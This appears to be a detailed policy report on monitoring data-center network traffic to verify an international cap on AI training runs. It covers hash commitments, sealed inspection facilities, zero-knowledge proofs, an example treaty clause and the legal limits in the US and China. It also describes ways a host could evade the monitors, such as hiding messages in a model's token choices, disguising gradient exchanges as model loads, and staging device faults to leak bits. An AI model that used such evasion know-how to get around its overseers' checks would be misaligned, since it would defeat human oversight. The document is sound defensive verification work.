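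An alarm means only that the chip did something its host had not declared. The monitor's alarm was on almost constantly during undeclared scientific-style calculations, and the monitor also flagged training that discarded every update and so produced no model.

Kimpson tested one small model, but a commercial host would have to record every kind of work it declared, perhaps for dozens of models. Inspectors would also need access to the power cables and probably a permanent presence on site.

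### Telling a fault from a violation

Suppose inspectors find that card C's record of 40 gigabytes is missing. The card may have restarted and lost the record, or the host may have deleted it. The numbers would be the same either way, so inspectors would need other evidence. They could check whether the card's log shows a restart at that time, whether cards with the same firmware have lost records elsewhere, and whether the losses happen mainly during one job. Faults can also cluster, for instance after a bad software update, so a pattern would justify more questions but wouldn't prove that the host deleted records.

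Cankaya calls this the attribution problem and warns of errors in both directions. If inspectors treat every fault as a violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of the danger of acting on ambiguous evidence. But if a host can pass off violations as faults, the checks will deter it less. Suppose the penalty for getting caught is 20 times what a state could gain by cheating. A 5 percent chance of getting caught would then cancel the expected gain. If the state can explain away half of all detections as malfunctions, the chance of detection must rise to 10 percent.

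The host also has reason to be suspicious, because the inspectors could rig their device to fail at chosen moments, and each failure could pass them one bit of secret information. Cankaya suggests that both sides agree on a maximum fault rate, above which an investigation would start.

The parties could run the system on permitted work before the agreement takes effect, to learn which faults are common and what causes them. They would also need a procedure that starts with simple questions, requires the host to disclose more if the answers are unsatisfactory, and ends by determining whether the fault was an error or intentional. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but does not by itself prove a violation.

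Cankaya leaves open what such an investigation would involve, because that is partly a political question. The one exception is that a host fails the test if it can't produce the data for a transfer inspectors chose to test, whatever the reason. This is harsh on a host with a broken disk, but the host can protect itself by keeping a second copy.

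## Could a host commit to its metadata without disclosing them?

In principle, the host can give inspectors a hash of its metadata instead of the metadata themselves. This hash commitment fixes the data at that moment, because nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash. If inspectors later ask about a certain hour, the host shows them the records for that hour, and they check that the records produce the hash they already hold.

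In the published designs, the host commits mainly to the contents of its traffic, which a metadata clause would let it keep secret. Inspectors would receive hashes of the contents as the traffic passed, then have a random sample of the contents checked in a sealed facility. This approach is the main alternative to disclosing metadata.

### From the tap to the answer

Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway at the edge of the data center, just inside the point where the host decrypts users' connections. Cankaya's later system overview describes what happens to the gateway's hashes. For a site that serves a language model, the steps are:

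1. **Capture.** The gateway collects packets in groups of, say, 150 and calculates one hash for the payloads in each group.
2. **Storage.** The host and the inspectors both save the hashes. The host also saves the original data and a list, called a manifest, of which prompts and answers each hash covers.
3. **Challenge.** Days or months later, the inspectors pick a hash at random and send it into the sealed facility, which is on the host's site.
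4. **Evidence.** The host gives the facility the original data behind that hash, along with the model and the settings it used.
5. **Check.** The facility's computers confirm that the data produce the hash. They then run the model again to confirm that it gives the same answers, and check whether the treaty allows this use.
6. **Result.** The facility releases an answer in a format that both sides agreed in advance, such as the number of the hash and "no violation".

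Suppose one answer has 120 tokens, the next has 70, and each token travels in its own packet. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the second hash starts with the remaining 40. If inspectors challenge the first hash, the host must supply both prompts and say where in the second answer the hash's coverage ends.

The size of the groups is a compromise between storage and the work needed to check a hash. For a site with 100,000 GPUs that sends 200 million tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that hashing every packet separately would produce 200 petabytes of hashes a year. Hashing packets in groups of 150 would reduce this to about 1.3 petabytes. One hash for a whole month would take almost no space, but the facility would have to repeat a month of work to check it.

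The host has to store much more than the inspectors do. A year of answers from this site would fill about 1,260 petabytes, or roughly €22.5 million worth of hard drives. Cankaya and colleagues consider this estimate pessimistic, because most of the data is repetitive formatting that the host could regenerate.

Customer objections may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Some AI services promise to delete prompts and answers immediately, and a host could not honor that promise if it had to keep the data used to compute every hash. A metadata clause avoids this conflict because the host never has to store what its customers wrote.

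### Inside the sealed facility

The facility would hold model weights and customer data next to computers that the inspectors' government supplied. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter there. For instance, a leaked "yes" or "no" could tell a rival whether a certain customer had asked about a certain subject.

Cankaya therefore recommends comparing results across at least three small clusters from separate suppliers, one of which a third party trusts. The inspectors send their challenges over a one-way fiber link, which has a laser only at their end and a receiver only at the other.

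Researchers have built simpler systems like this for nuclear inspections, such as CIVET, which analyzes radiation readings from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether it passed. But Cankaya points out that three decades of work on electronics that rival states could both trust have succeeded only with very simple chips. Rerunning AI models requires some of the most complex chips in existence, so the design compares separate machines instead of trusting any one of them.

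The parties would also have to decide how many facilities to build. Building one at every data center would keep all sensitive data on site, but the parties would have more sites to guard. A shared facility would be easier to protect, but the host would have to send its sensitive data there. Cankaya estimates that a facility could be as small as three server racks, so guarding it very strictly may be practical.

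### Headers and hashes, or hashes only

In Cankaya's April 2026 research note, the tap logs readable headers and hashes of the contents. In the later overview, inspectors receive only the hashes. The tap doesn't send timestamps, because a dishonest device could hide information in their last digits. Instead, each side records when each hash arrives.

| What inspectors want to know | Headers and hashes | Hashes only |
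|---|---|---|
| Which machines exchanged data | Yes | No, apart from what the host claims |
| How much data crossed the link | Yes | Roughly, from the number of hashes |
| Whether hundreds of machines pause and exchange data together | Yes, if the taps cover their links | No |
| What a transfer contained | Only after a challenge | Only after a challenge |

A host that discloses only hashes hides nearly everything that headers expose, such as its customers' addresses, the size of each gradient exchange and the layout of its cluster. But if every hash covers 150 packets, the number of hashes per hour still shows how busy the site is. The host could hide this by keeping the number of packets per hour constant.

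If the host commits to its metadata without disclosing them, the inspectors can no longer notice something odd in the records, such as a ring of 50 servers, and investigate it. They have to rely on random challenges instead. The host could give them a public version of the manifest, with labels such as "prompt completion" or "file download", so that they could choose what kind of transfer to challenge. These labels are only the host's claims until the facility checks them.

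Each challenge gives much stronger evidence than a header can, because the facility checks what the machines calculated. Inspectors can also recheck old hashes later with better software, so a host that disguises a training run would have to evade detection by programs that haven't been written yet.

### Committing to the metadata themselves

A host that refuses to let its traffic contents enter any shared facility could still commit to its flow records. If each of the 256 network cards in Cankaya's example unit writes two records a second, the unit produces about 44 million a day. The host could combine them in a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers two hashes from the level below and a single 32-byte hash at the top covers the whole day. To prove later that a record was in the tree, the host needs to show only that record and 26 hashes.

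The inspectors could then ask for all the records from four random hours each month, which would be less than 1 percent of the host's records. A training run that continued for the whole month would appear in all four, and the host could not pause it at the right times because the inspectors would choose the hours afterward. A host that trained during only half of the hours would have about a 6 percent chance of avoiding all four (½⁴).

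This would hide most changes in customer demand, but it would not hide the size of a model in training, because one hour of detailed records contains hundreds of gradient exchanges. To hide the model's size too, the host could send the four hours of records to a sealed facility that reports only whether a run exceeded the treaty's cap. That facility would hold no weights or prompts, so a leak would do less damage.

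The commitment doesn't make the records true, so inspectors would still need their own counters on some of the links.

### What the tap should hash

Amodo Design lists four possible meanings of "hashing all network traffic":

- **The whole signal for each packet**, including the marks that separate it from the next one
- **The Ethernet frame**, meaning the payload and all its headers
- **The payload alone**
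- **The reassembled data**, after the tap has removed the headers and put the pieces of a message back together

If the hash covers the headers, the host must be able to reproduce them exactly. Hosts rarely keep headers for long, and many headers contain random values, so an honest host that lost one value would fail the challenge. The Ethernet addresses also change at each routing step, so two taps on the same route would calculate different hashes for the same packet.

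Cankaya and colleagues chose to hash only the payload, which avoids both problems. But the hash then provides no evidence of the data's sender or destination. To cover those facts, a clause would have to require a separate commitment to the headers or flow records.

If the tap reassembled data before hashing it, inspectors would get hashes that each match a complete file or answer. But the tap would then need more complicated software, which would give attackers more to exploit. Cankaya prefers a simple tap that hashes pieces of data without identifying them and leaves the sealed facility to reassemble them later.

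### Why a hash can give away what it covers

An inspector can test a guess about hashed data by hashing the guess and checking whether the result matches, even though nobody can run a hash function backward. If each hash covered one token in a standard message format, the inspector could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary once and then read every answer by looking up its hashes.

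Longer sequences are harder to guess. Cankaya and colleagues consider an attacker with one specialized chip that calculates 200 trillion hashes a second, the speed of a Bitcoin-mining machine. In a month it could try 5.2 × 10²⁰ sequences. With *V* possible tokens at each position, that is enough to guess every sequence of up to *n* tokens, where:

*n* = log(5.2 × 10²⁰) / log(*V*)

For *V* = 200,000, *n* is 3.9. But real text is predictable, and if only about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position, *n* rises to almost 7. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend sending at least 10 tokens per message or hashing many packets together. Hashing 100 packets together eliminates the problem.

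Metadata are much easier to guess than text. A 400-gigabit link can carry at most 15 trillion bytes in five minutes, so the same chip could try every possible five-minute total in less than a tenth of a second. If the search also had to cover which two of the 256 cards had exchanged the data, it would take about 80 minutes. A chip designed for this purpose might be 100 times slower but would still finish in under six days.

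The standard remedy is to add a secret random number *r* to each record *m* before hashing:

*c* = H(*r*, *m*)

The host gives the inspectors the commitment *c* and keeps the random number *r* secret. An inspector who guesses the record correctly can't confirm it without also guessing *r*, which is practically impossible if *r* has 32 random bytes. When the host discloses a record, it also reveals that record's *r*. Each record needs its own random number because proving that one record is in a Merkle tree reveals the hash of its neighbor, and inspectors could otherwise test guesses about the neighboring record against that hash.

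### Hashes of encrypted traffic

If the host encrypts a link, the tap can only hash the encrypted data, and the sealed facility can't check the contents without the key, so the host would have to keep its session keys as well. If the keys existed only inside protected hardware, the commitment would be worth little more than a packet count.

The host should also commit to the keys. With some common encryption methods, including AES-GCM, a sender can create one ciphertext that decrypts to different messages under two keys. A host could use one key to send forbidden instructions, then give the facility the other key and an innocent message. Recording a hash of the key when the connection opens would prevent this.

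### How the host can watch the tap

A host will worry that the inspectors' tap is sending out more than hashes. Cankaya and colleagues would put an optical splitter on the fiber that carries the hashes to the inspectors, so that the host receives the same signal. The host has the original data, so it can calculate the hashes itself and compare them with what the tap sent. If the tap replaced even one hash with a piece of a customer's prompt, the comparison would fail.

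A rigged tap could still send correct hashes and hide a message in their timing or in small changes in the light's brightness. To stop this, the host's own equipment receives the hashes, converts them to electrical signals and sends them out again as new light at fixed times. The inspectors don't trust that equipment, so they add another splitter after it and check that the hashes came through unchanged.

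The gateway on the main link needs similar supervision, since it could alter the host's traffic as well as hash it. Splitters before and after the gateway would let the host compare what went in with what came out.

In this arrangement, the two sides have to trust the same splitters and one-way optical parts, but not the same chip. The optical parts are simple enough for both sides to inspect, for example by examining a fused-glass splitter under a microscope.

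### What the taps would cost

Cankaya's research note estimates the price of the equipment as a share of the total cost of the data center.

| Where the taps go | What they record | Share of data center cost |
|---|---|---|
| North-south links | Hashes of all traffic | About 0.01% |
| Storage network | Hashes of all traffic | About 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Compute network | Random samples | About 0.2% to 1.5% |

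The north-south estimate is for 200,000 GPUs. At 0.77 gigabits per second for every 256 GPUs, they would send about 600 gigabits per second while serving text. Cankaya had no data on what else crosses the boundary of a real site, so the estimate allows for 100 times as much. Tapping that much traffic would take about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. Colossus 1, the xAI data center used for comparison, cost about $9.3 billion. Even if the estimate is too low by a factor of ten, the taps would cost about 0.1% as much as the data center.

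The storage estimate depends more on the host's behavior. It assumes that the network averages 6 percent of its capacity and that the host never fills all its storage links at once, so the taps need to handle only 12 percent. The chips and receivers for a 256-GPU unit would then cost $35,000 to $60,000. If the fiber is unsuitable for splitters, replacing part of it adds about $40,000. The note also gives a higher range of 0.6 to 0.75 percent without this replacement, but its own price list supports the lower range.

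Sampling the links between units has the lowest estimated cost for the compute network, and the cost rises for links deeper inside the units. This design also needs an optical switch for each unit to choose which link to record. Cankaya cites an estimate that the world's stock is equivalent to 15 million H100 GPUs, and covering it would take about 58,600 switches. Manufacturers made around 10,000 in 2023, and one forecast puts production at just over 50,000 in 2029. Cankaya therefore suggests starting with north-south taps and adding the others over months or years.

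All these figures are for parts only and leave out guards, enclosures, the sealed facility and the host's storage. Hard drives for 100,000 GPUs would cost €22.5 million, far more than the north-south taps for 200,000.

### What engineers have built

Nobody has yet shown the whole system working. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway is a design, supported by a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second. Similar recording equipment exists for other purposes. The German stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices built around programmable chips to copy and timestamp the traffic on its network. But the exchange owns these devices, so it doesn't have to deal with two parties that distrust each other's hardware.

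Amodo Design's experiments come closest to testing the hashing. An ordinary server kept up with a 400-gigabit link when the packets were large. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network card is designed for links of that speed, but its built-in encryption circuits reached only about 162 gigabits per second because each packet had to travel from memory to the circuits and back. Amodo Design concludes that large sites will probably need programmable or custom chips, which it has not yet tested.

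The successful server tests also only partly apply to a commitment scheme. The fastest methods, SipHash and AES-GMAC, use a secret key. If only the inspectors know the key, the host can't recalculate the fingerprints to check what the tap is sending. If the host also knows the key, it can construct different data with the same AES-GMAC fingerprint, so the fingerprint doesn't commit the host to the original data.

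The fingerprint's length also matters. With *N* possible values, the first accidental repeat comes after about √(π*N*/2) packets. At 12 million packets a second, a 64-bit fingerprint would repeat within eight minutes and a 128-bit one after about 61,000 years. But a host that deliberately searched for two messages with the same 128-bit fingerprint would need only about 2⁶⁴ attempts, or roughly a day at the mining chip's speed. A commitment should therefore use a 256-bit hash without a key.

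Amodo Design tested only one method of this kind, BLAKE3. It kept up with the link only when packets had 9,000 bytes, more than twice the RoCEv2 limit. BLAKE3 is faster on larger inputs, so hashing packets in groups might solve the problem. Cankaya and colleagues instead propose SHA-3, another hash without a key. They estimate from published circuit designs that it could handle a 400-gigabit link with about 13 percent of the logic on a $4,000 programmable chip.

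### Proving facts about records without showing them

A zero-knowledge proof would let the host prove a fact about its records without showing them to anyone, even a sealed facility. In general, the host proves that it knows some secret data *w* for which an agreed program *C* gives a certain result:

*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*

For traffic records, *x* would include both the hash at the top of the day's Merkle tree and the treaty's cap on traffic between groups of servers. The secret *w* would be the flow records and their random numbers. The program would recalculate the tree from the records, add up the bytes for each pair of groups and compare each total with the cap. The result *y* would be "within the cap" or "over the cap", and the inspectors would learn nothing else.

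The system for internet providers by An, Zhu and colleagues, described earlier, already works in a similar way. But they tested it on only four simulated routers, while an AI site would have thousands of network cards.

Some checks need only simple arithmetic. A Pedersen commitment hides a byte count *b* with a random number *r* as follows, where *g* and *h* are fixed public values:

*C* = *g*ᵇ · *h*ʳ

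Multiplying two such commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their byte counts. In the earlier example with four network cards, the inspectors could multiply the commitments for data sent, then divide by those for data received and lost. If the totals balance, the byte counts cancel out and only a power of *h* remains. The host reveals the exponent, which shows that the totals balance without showing how many bytes any card sent.

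More complicated rules would need a full zero-knowledge proof, and it is uncertain how much computation that would take. Adding and comparing byte counts is easy, but the proof must also recalculate the hash of every record, and there are 44 million records a day for each unit. Using five-minute totals would reduce this to about 74,000 records a day.

The best timing figures are for a related task, proving that a language model produced a certain answer. *Sable* (2026), a paper on one such proof system, compares the time that several systems need per model weight and token. The older zkLLM takes 30.2 trillionths of a second, and the newer FlashProve takes 0.56. Part of the difference comes from newer hardware, and the systems don't all prove the same thing.

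At FlashProve's speed, a proof for a model that uses 10 billion weights per token would take about 6 seconds for 1,024 tokens. A GPU that performs 400 trillion operations per second could do the original calculation in about 0.05 seconds, so the proof takes roughly 100 times as long. Proving every answer would be impractical, but proving 3,000 randomly chosen answers a day would take one GPU less than five hours. If all the proofs succeeded, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.1 percent of the answers were misreported. Proofs for longer prompts would take more time.

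These figures suggest that proofs about the contents of traffic are becoming practical, though they don't show how much computation a proof about traffic would take, because running a model is mostly matrix multiplication and a traffic proof would be mostly hashing. Exact matching is still difficult, since the proof must round its numbers the same way the host's chips do. *Sable* specifies every rounding step but is not yet zero-knowledge. Cankaya treats such proofs as a backup that could replace the sealed facility if they improve.

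For a host, proofs about traffic have an advantage over proofs about a model's answers, because a proof about byte counts needs no information about the model. According to Cankaya, most systems for proofs about answers hide the model's weights but require the host to publish the model's architecture, such as the number of layers.

The drawback for inspectors is that a proof covers only the checks they thought to specify. If the program checks traffic between groups of servers, a host can train inside one group and still pass, and the inspectors will never see the odd pattern that might have made them suspicious.

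## What would a workable clause have to specify?

A treaty could use any one of the four approaches or combine them. The table compares them, assuming the host may try to cheat.

| | What inspectors can establish | What the host exposes | Hardware needed | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cleartext headers** | Which machines exchanged data, and how much, from the inspectors' own recordings | Exact size and time of every transfer, cluster layout, customers' addresses | A tap and recorder on each link, and encryption that starts after the headers | The host writes false headers or uses a link without a tap |
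| **Fixed telemetry** | How busy each machine or group of machines is | Little with long averages, but the rhythm of the work with short ones | Counters that most equipment already has | The host's own devices report false numbers |
| **Signed flow summaries** | Which machines exchanged data, how much and when | Cluster layout, size of jobs, approximate size of models | Network cards with signing keys and firmware that both states have checked | A card counts wrongly and signs the result |
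| **Hash commitments** | That records or contents shown later are the original ones | Almost nothing until a challenge | Hashing equipment, storage, and a sealed facility if the hashes cover contents | The random challenges miss a violation, or the facility leaks |

Averaged telemetry, flow summaries and hashes work well together. Averaged telemetry reveals little, so the host can send it routinely. Flow summaries reveal much more, so they can stay on the host's site until something looks wrong. If the host delivers a hash of the summaries in advance, it can't change them undetected. Cleartext headers are harder to combine with the others because a host can't make them readable only during suspicious hours.

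Even hashing the contents of the traffic wouldn't rule out hidden messages. A language model chooses each word from several likely ones, and a host could steer those choices to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could get past a check that reruns the model and tolerates small rounding differences. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 GPUs could send out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Repeating the calculations exactly could almost entirely prevent this. A metadata clause can't address hidden messages at all, because the host may encrypt whatever it likes, so inspectors have to rely on the amount of traffic.

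### An example clause

The wording below is an original illustration with example numbers, written for an imagined treaty that bans training runs of more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The host has declared that the site only serves models, and it must declare any smaller training job it wants to run there. The site has 10,240 GPUs in 40 groups of 32 servers, and each GPU can perform at most 1,000 trillion operations per second.

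1. **Covered links.** The host shall declare and monitor every link that connects a group of servers to another group, to storage or to the outside world. No group may contain enough chips to reach the training cap within a year.
2. **Encryption.** The host may encrypt the content of any traffic. It shall not use encryption, tunnels or dummy data in a way that makes a field in the annex false or unavailable.
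3. **Routine reports.** The host shall report the fields in the annex on schedule. Every hour, it shall also deliver a signed hash of that hour's flow summaries.
4. **Detailed records.** The host shall keep the flow summaries for one year, on its own site, in a store that both parties have sealed.
5. **Independent counts.** Inspectors may attach their own byte counters to 20 covered links, which they choose at random every week.
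6. **Exemptions.** The host may exceed an alarm level to load a model if it gives an hour's notice. Each group may receive a model in this way up to ten times a month.
7. **Anomalies.** When a report exceeds an alarm level, the host shall explain it within 24 hours. If the inspectors reject the explanation, they may read the flow summaries for the groups and hours in question. They may also visit the site within seven days of the alarm.
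8. **Faults.** The host shall report a failed monitoring device within an hour. If it can't replace the device within 12 hours, it shall stop the affected group's work.
9. **Use of the data.** The inspecting state shall use the data only to check compliance. It shall not pass them to companies or use them for intelligence, trade or military purposes, and it shall delete routine reports after two years.
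10. **Revision.** A joint technical commission shall review the annex every six months, and whenever the host plans to install a new type of chip or network. The host shall not use the new hardware at the site until the parties have agreed how to monitor it.

The annex would contain the fields:

| Field | Period | Precision | Delivery | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data each group sends to other groups, and data it receives from them | 5 minutes | Rounded up to the next 50 GB | Every hour | Above 100 GB in three periods within a day |
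| The same two totals | 1 day | Rounded up to the next 250 GB | Next day | Above 500 GB |
| Data each group reads from storage | 1 day | Rounded up to the next 1,000 GB | Next day | None |
| Power each group uses | 5 minutes | Nearest 10 kilowatts | Every hour | None |
| Data leaving the site | 1 day | Rounded up to the next 10,000 GB | After a week | Agreed for each site |

### The reasons for each part

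**Covered links.** Network records can't reveal training inside a group, so the clause limits how much training one group can do. At full speed, 317 of these chips would take a year to reach the cap, and a group of 256 would take about 452 days. Smaller sites would need monitoring too. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to split training across many sites with little loss of efficiency.

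**Encryption.** The annex specifies what verification requires, which SALT II never did. The host's encryption is legal, whatever its purpose, if inspectors receive every field the annex lists and the values are correct.

**Routine reports.** The five-minute alarm would catch large bursts, and the daily alarm is for a host that spreads its traffic out. Suppose the host trains a model with 100 billion weights, puts a copy in each of four groups, and uses a low-communication method. Each group must send 300 gigabytes every time the copies combine their results. To stay within 500 gigabytes a day, each group could do this only about once every 14 hours. With 10-second steps, that is a tenth as often as in the DiLoCo test by Sarbakysh and Moskvin. The parties would need to test whether training still works at that rate.

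A host that keeps its promise would reveal little in these reports, because groups that only serve models need to exchange almost no data. But some honest hosts will need higher limits, for instance to send KV caches between groups. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose that the inspector set a default limit and that a host with unusual needs negotiate a higher one.

**Independent counts.** Sarbakysh and Moskvin would also have the host confirm that its monitoring covers every link and that nobody has altered the numbers. The host's word is not enough if verification has to work against a state determined to hide violations, the standard Baker and colleagues set. If the host falsified the counts on a tenth of the covered links, independent counters on 20 randomly chosen links would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one falsified link, rising to 98.5 percent after a second weekly draw.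 The counters would not help with undeclared links.

**Exemptions.** Loading a model can look like a violation, as it did in the four-GPU prototype. The clause has no exemption for this, unlike START I, which exempted some flights. A cheater could disguise gradient exchanges as exempt model loads, but ten exemptions a month would add little to the 50 or so exchanges that the daily limit already allows.

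A year of detailed records, in the form of flow summaries for all 40 groups, would take up about 130 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. The records would stay on the host's site because no state can prove that it has deleted every copy of a file. Inspectors would read them at a terminal that logs each query, and the host would see the log. However, the host could learn from the queries what the inspectors look for and adjust its behavior.

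**Faults.** Inspectors need to know how many failures are normal. Cankaya and colleagues use Meta's records from training its Llama 3 model to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. The example site would have about five a day at that rate. If failures were independent, thirteen or more would happen by chance in one day about once every year and a half. Meta's records cover interruptions to training rather than lost traffic records, so the parties would have to measure for themselves how often monitoring devices fail.

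The 12-hour limit restricts how much unmonitored training a single failure allows. Even if all 40 groups lost monitoring at once and trained at full speed for 12 hours, they would complete only about 4 percent of a run at the cap. A host could also stage failures to send hidden messages, but Cankaya and colleagues calculate that this would carry at most about 1,000 bits a day at a site with 200,000 GPUs.

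**Revision.** Faster chips would quickly make the definition of a group obsolete. If each chip were five times as fast, a group could contain only 63 of them, fewer than the 72 GPUs in one of NVIDIA's current NVL72 racks. The parties would then have to monitor traffic inside the rack, use the chips' own counters or raise the cap. Better training methods might also let a run below the cap produce a model that the parties had meant to prevent. Changing the annex wouldn't solve that, so they would have to renegotiate the cap itself.

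### One alarm from start to finish

At midnight on Monday, a research team at the example site starts training the 100-billion-weight model on groups 7 to 10. The copies combine their results every 500 steps, about every 83 minutes.

The third exchange happens at 4:10 a.m. The 5:00 report shows that each of the four groups sent and received 350 gigabytes in three separate five-minute periods. (The true figure is about 303 gigabytes, including headers.) This exceeds the alarm level, so the inspectors ask for an explanation.

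At 8 p.m., the host replies that it was loading a new model and that the groups had passed the weights on to each other. This could explain why data moved in both directions. But the host had given no notice, and the reports already show 14 exchanges at regular intervals, which is more times than anyone needs to load a model in a day.

The inspectors reject the explanation and open the sealed store on Tuesday morning. They confirm that the flow summaries match the hashes they received on Monday, then read the records for the four groups. Group 7 sends data to group 8, 8 to 9, 9 to 10, and 10 back to 7, always in equal amounts. The groups read almost nothing from storage before the exchanges, although they would have needed to load a new model's weights from somewhere. The inspectors conclude that the groups are probably training.

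On Wednesday at noon, the host admits that its researchers were adjusting an existing model and had not declared the job. The inspectors now need to know whether the job could have broken the cap. They can work out an upper limit without knowing anything about the model:

1,024 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 216,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10²³ operations

That is about 2 percent of the cap. At full speed, the four groups would need 113 days to reach it. The inspectors also check the older routine reports, which show no alarms for these groups, so this was probably not the last stage of a longer run.

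The two governments record an undeclared job and a false explanation, but not a forbidden training run. The host may finish the job if it declares an end date and lets inspectors read the four groups' flow summaries every week until then. The host has revealed the approximate size of one experimental model, but the detailed records of the other 36 groups have stayed sealed.

If the host had refused to open the store, or if the records had not matched the hashes, the inspectors would have visited the site by the following Monday. The deadline is short because all 40 groups together could reach the cap in about 11 days. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article about lessons from arms control, also argues that detection comes too late to serve as a warning if the host has already trained and copied a model. It recommends agreeing in advance on a scale of consequences, such as stricter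 inspections or suspended market access.

### What domestic law allows

Private companies would have to produce most of this data, so the clause has to comply with each country's laws. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), a student article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, examines what the US government could make cloud companies report about their customers. It does not cover reports to foreign inspectors, but the US government would probably have to collect the data or order companies to provide it, so similar legal limits would apply. A treaty could not remove these limits, because under the Supreme Court's 1957 decision in *Reid v. Covert*, international agreements can't override constitutional rights.

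The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches. Courts have generally held that it does not cover information that customers voluntarily give a company, such as the phone numbers they dial. Lu expects usage logs to fall outside its protection for the same reason. Encrypted content is likely to be protected, because encrypting data is a deliberate step to keep it private. Courts have not yet decided this for data in the cloud, and some legal scholars disagree that encryption creates a right to Fourth Amendment protection.

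By this reasoning, five-minute totals for 32 servers should cause few problems. Packet-level records of customers' traffic might be treated differently, since researchers have used such records to infer what users were discussing. In 2018, the Supreme Court protected phone location records, partly because they were so revealing, even though phone companies already held them.

The First Amendment also limits what the government can force a company to say. Courts usually let it require companies to disclose factual, uncontroversial information if that isn't too burdensome. A byte count should pass this test, but a company's opinion on whether a model could help hackers might not. Lu argues that forcing a company to write decryption tools would probably violate the amendment. This is disputed, and the best-known case ended without a ruling in 2016, when the FBI found another way into an iPhone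 it wanted Apple to unlock.

The federal Stored Communications Act also restricts access to content. Stanford CIS (2026), the internet law center at Stanford Law School, argues that the act requires a warrant for users' prompts and a model's answers. An article on the legal site Lawfare also treats prompts, and data that customers upload to a cloud service, as content under the act. Random checks of hashed prompts could therefore need new legislation, while a clause limited to metadata would face fewer obstacles.

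China's Data Security Law of 2021 prohibits organizations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether treaty inspectors would count as such a body. But the Chinese government would have signed the treaty, so it could approve the agreed metadata fields in advance. The US government has less freedom, because a company or customer could challenge the clause in court.

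### Can better verification make agreement harder?

Daley argues that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse. He considers a US-China agreement under which both states declare large training runs in advance. Inspectors need data to check the declarations, but the same data can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could learn more by combining this data with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific publications, or by keeping it and analyzing it again years later with better AI.

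A host that fears spying will provide less data, which leaves inspectors less certain. Opponents of the agreement can then cite this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which makes the host more worried. Daley concludes that a technically better monitoring system could leave the two sides with fewer terms they would both accept.

He also thinks that no technical test can determine how much verification is enough. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from seismologists. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, the hardest to verify. The alarm levels in the example clause could cause similar arguments. An opponent could call the whole clause worthless because the host may still exchange gradients every 14 hours,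 and never show that anyone can train a useful model that way.

The best reply is to give inspectors answers instead of data. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes methods that let one side run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to the other. Both sides can examine the program beforehand, and unlike a human inspector, it can't retain anything it wasn't designed to keep. The nonprofit OpenMined has demonstrated such an exchange with the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic.

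At the example site, an agreed program could report only whether each group had stayed within its limits during each hour. With 40 groups, that is at most 960 yes-or-no answers a day. If almost all of them are yes, a rival learns very little from them, even with much better AI. This largely answers Daley's worry about stored data, although alarms and outages would still reveal something. As with zero-knowledge proofs, inspectors could no longer notice unusual patterns below the limits.

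Harack concedes that today's confidential computing may not protect state secrets, because its designers did not expect attacks by great powers. In the longer term, he proposes a very secure, neutral data center that both sides oversee. In the 2025 report, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data center computing but could do so after five years of serious effort. Until then, a host should assume that the other state will keep its routine reports forever, and choose how precise to make them accordingly.

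Even with a perfect system, each government would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Daley suggests that agencies, companies and independent scientists from both countries test monitoring systems together before negotiations begin, to measure what the systems detect and what they leak. Scientists did similar work for the treaty banning all nuclear tests, but it took two decades, so he recommends short cycles of testing and revision for AI. Joint tests would make it harder for opponents to exaggerate a weakness, if both governments trusted the people running them.

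### Who would lose more, the leader or the follower?

The leading country would probably lose more than its rival from equal disclosure. Its training methods are more valuable to copy, and advance notice of its next large run would give the rival time to respond. Daley expects a leader to have little reason to join if it believes a big enough lead would be permanent. It has more reason if it thinks its rival could catch up, since it would then want advance notice too.

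The reports could also hurt the follower by exposing its weaknesses, though its methods may be less worth copying. If the follower were under export controls, its rival could learn from its power use and outages how well the controls were working. The example clause therefore bans using the data for trade purposes, but the follower would have no good way to check that its rival obeyed.

NIPP, an American national security think tank, is more skeptical. It argues that China gains by slowing other countries down while it tries to speed up. Reciprocal monitoring is meant to prevent this, and it could do so at declared sites if the records were reliable, but it would not reveal a secret data center. NIPP also objects that arms control works by counting and limiting weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. This is a strong objection to a treaty to limit AI as a whole, but a weaker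 one to a cap on training runs, which need large numbers of chips that inspectors can count.

The two sides could try to balance their losses by letting the leader report less precisely. But that would give the follower less precise information about the leader's training runs, which are what it would worry about most. The leader might instead accept equal reporting in return for something outside the clause, such as stronger guarantees against secret sites.
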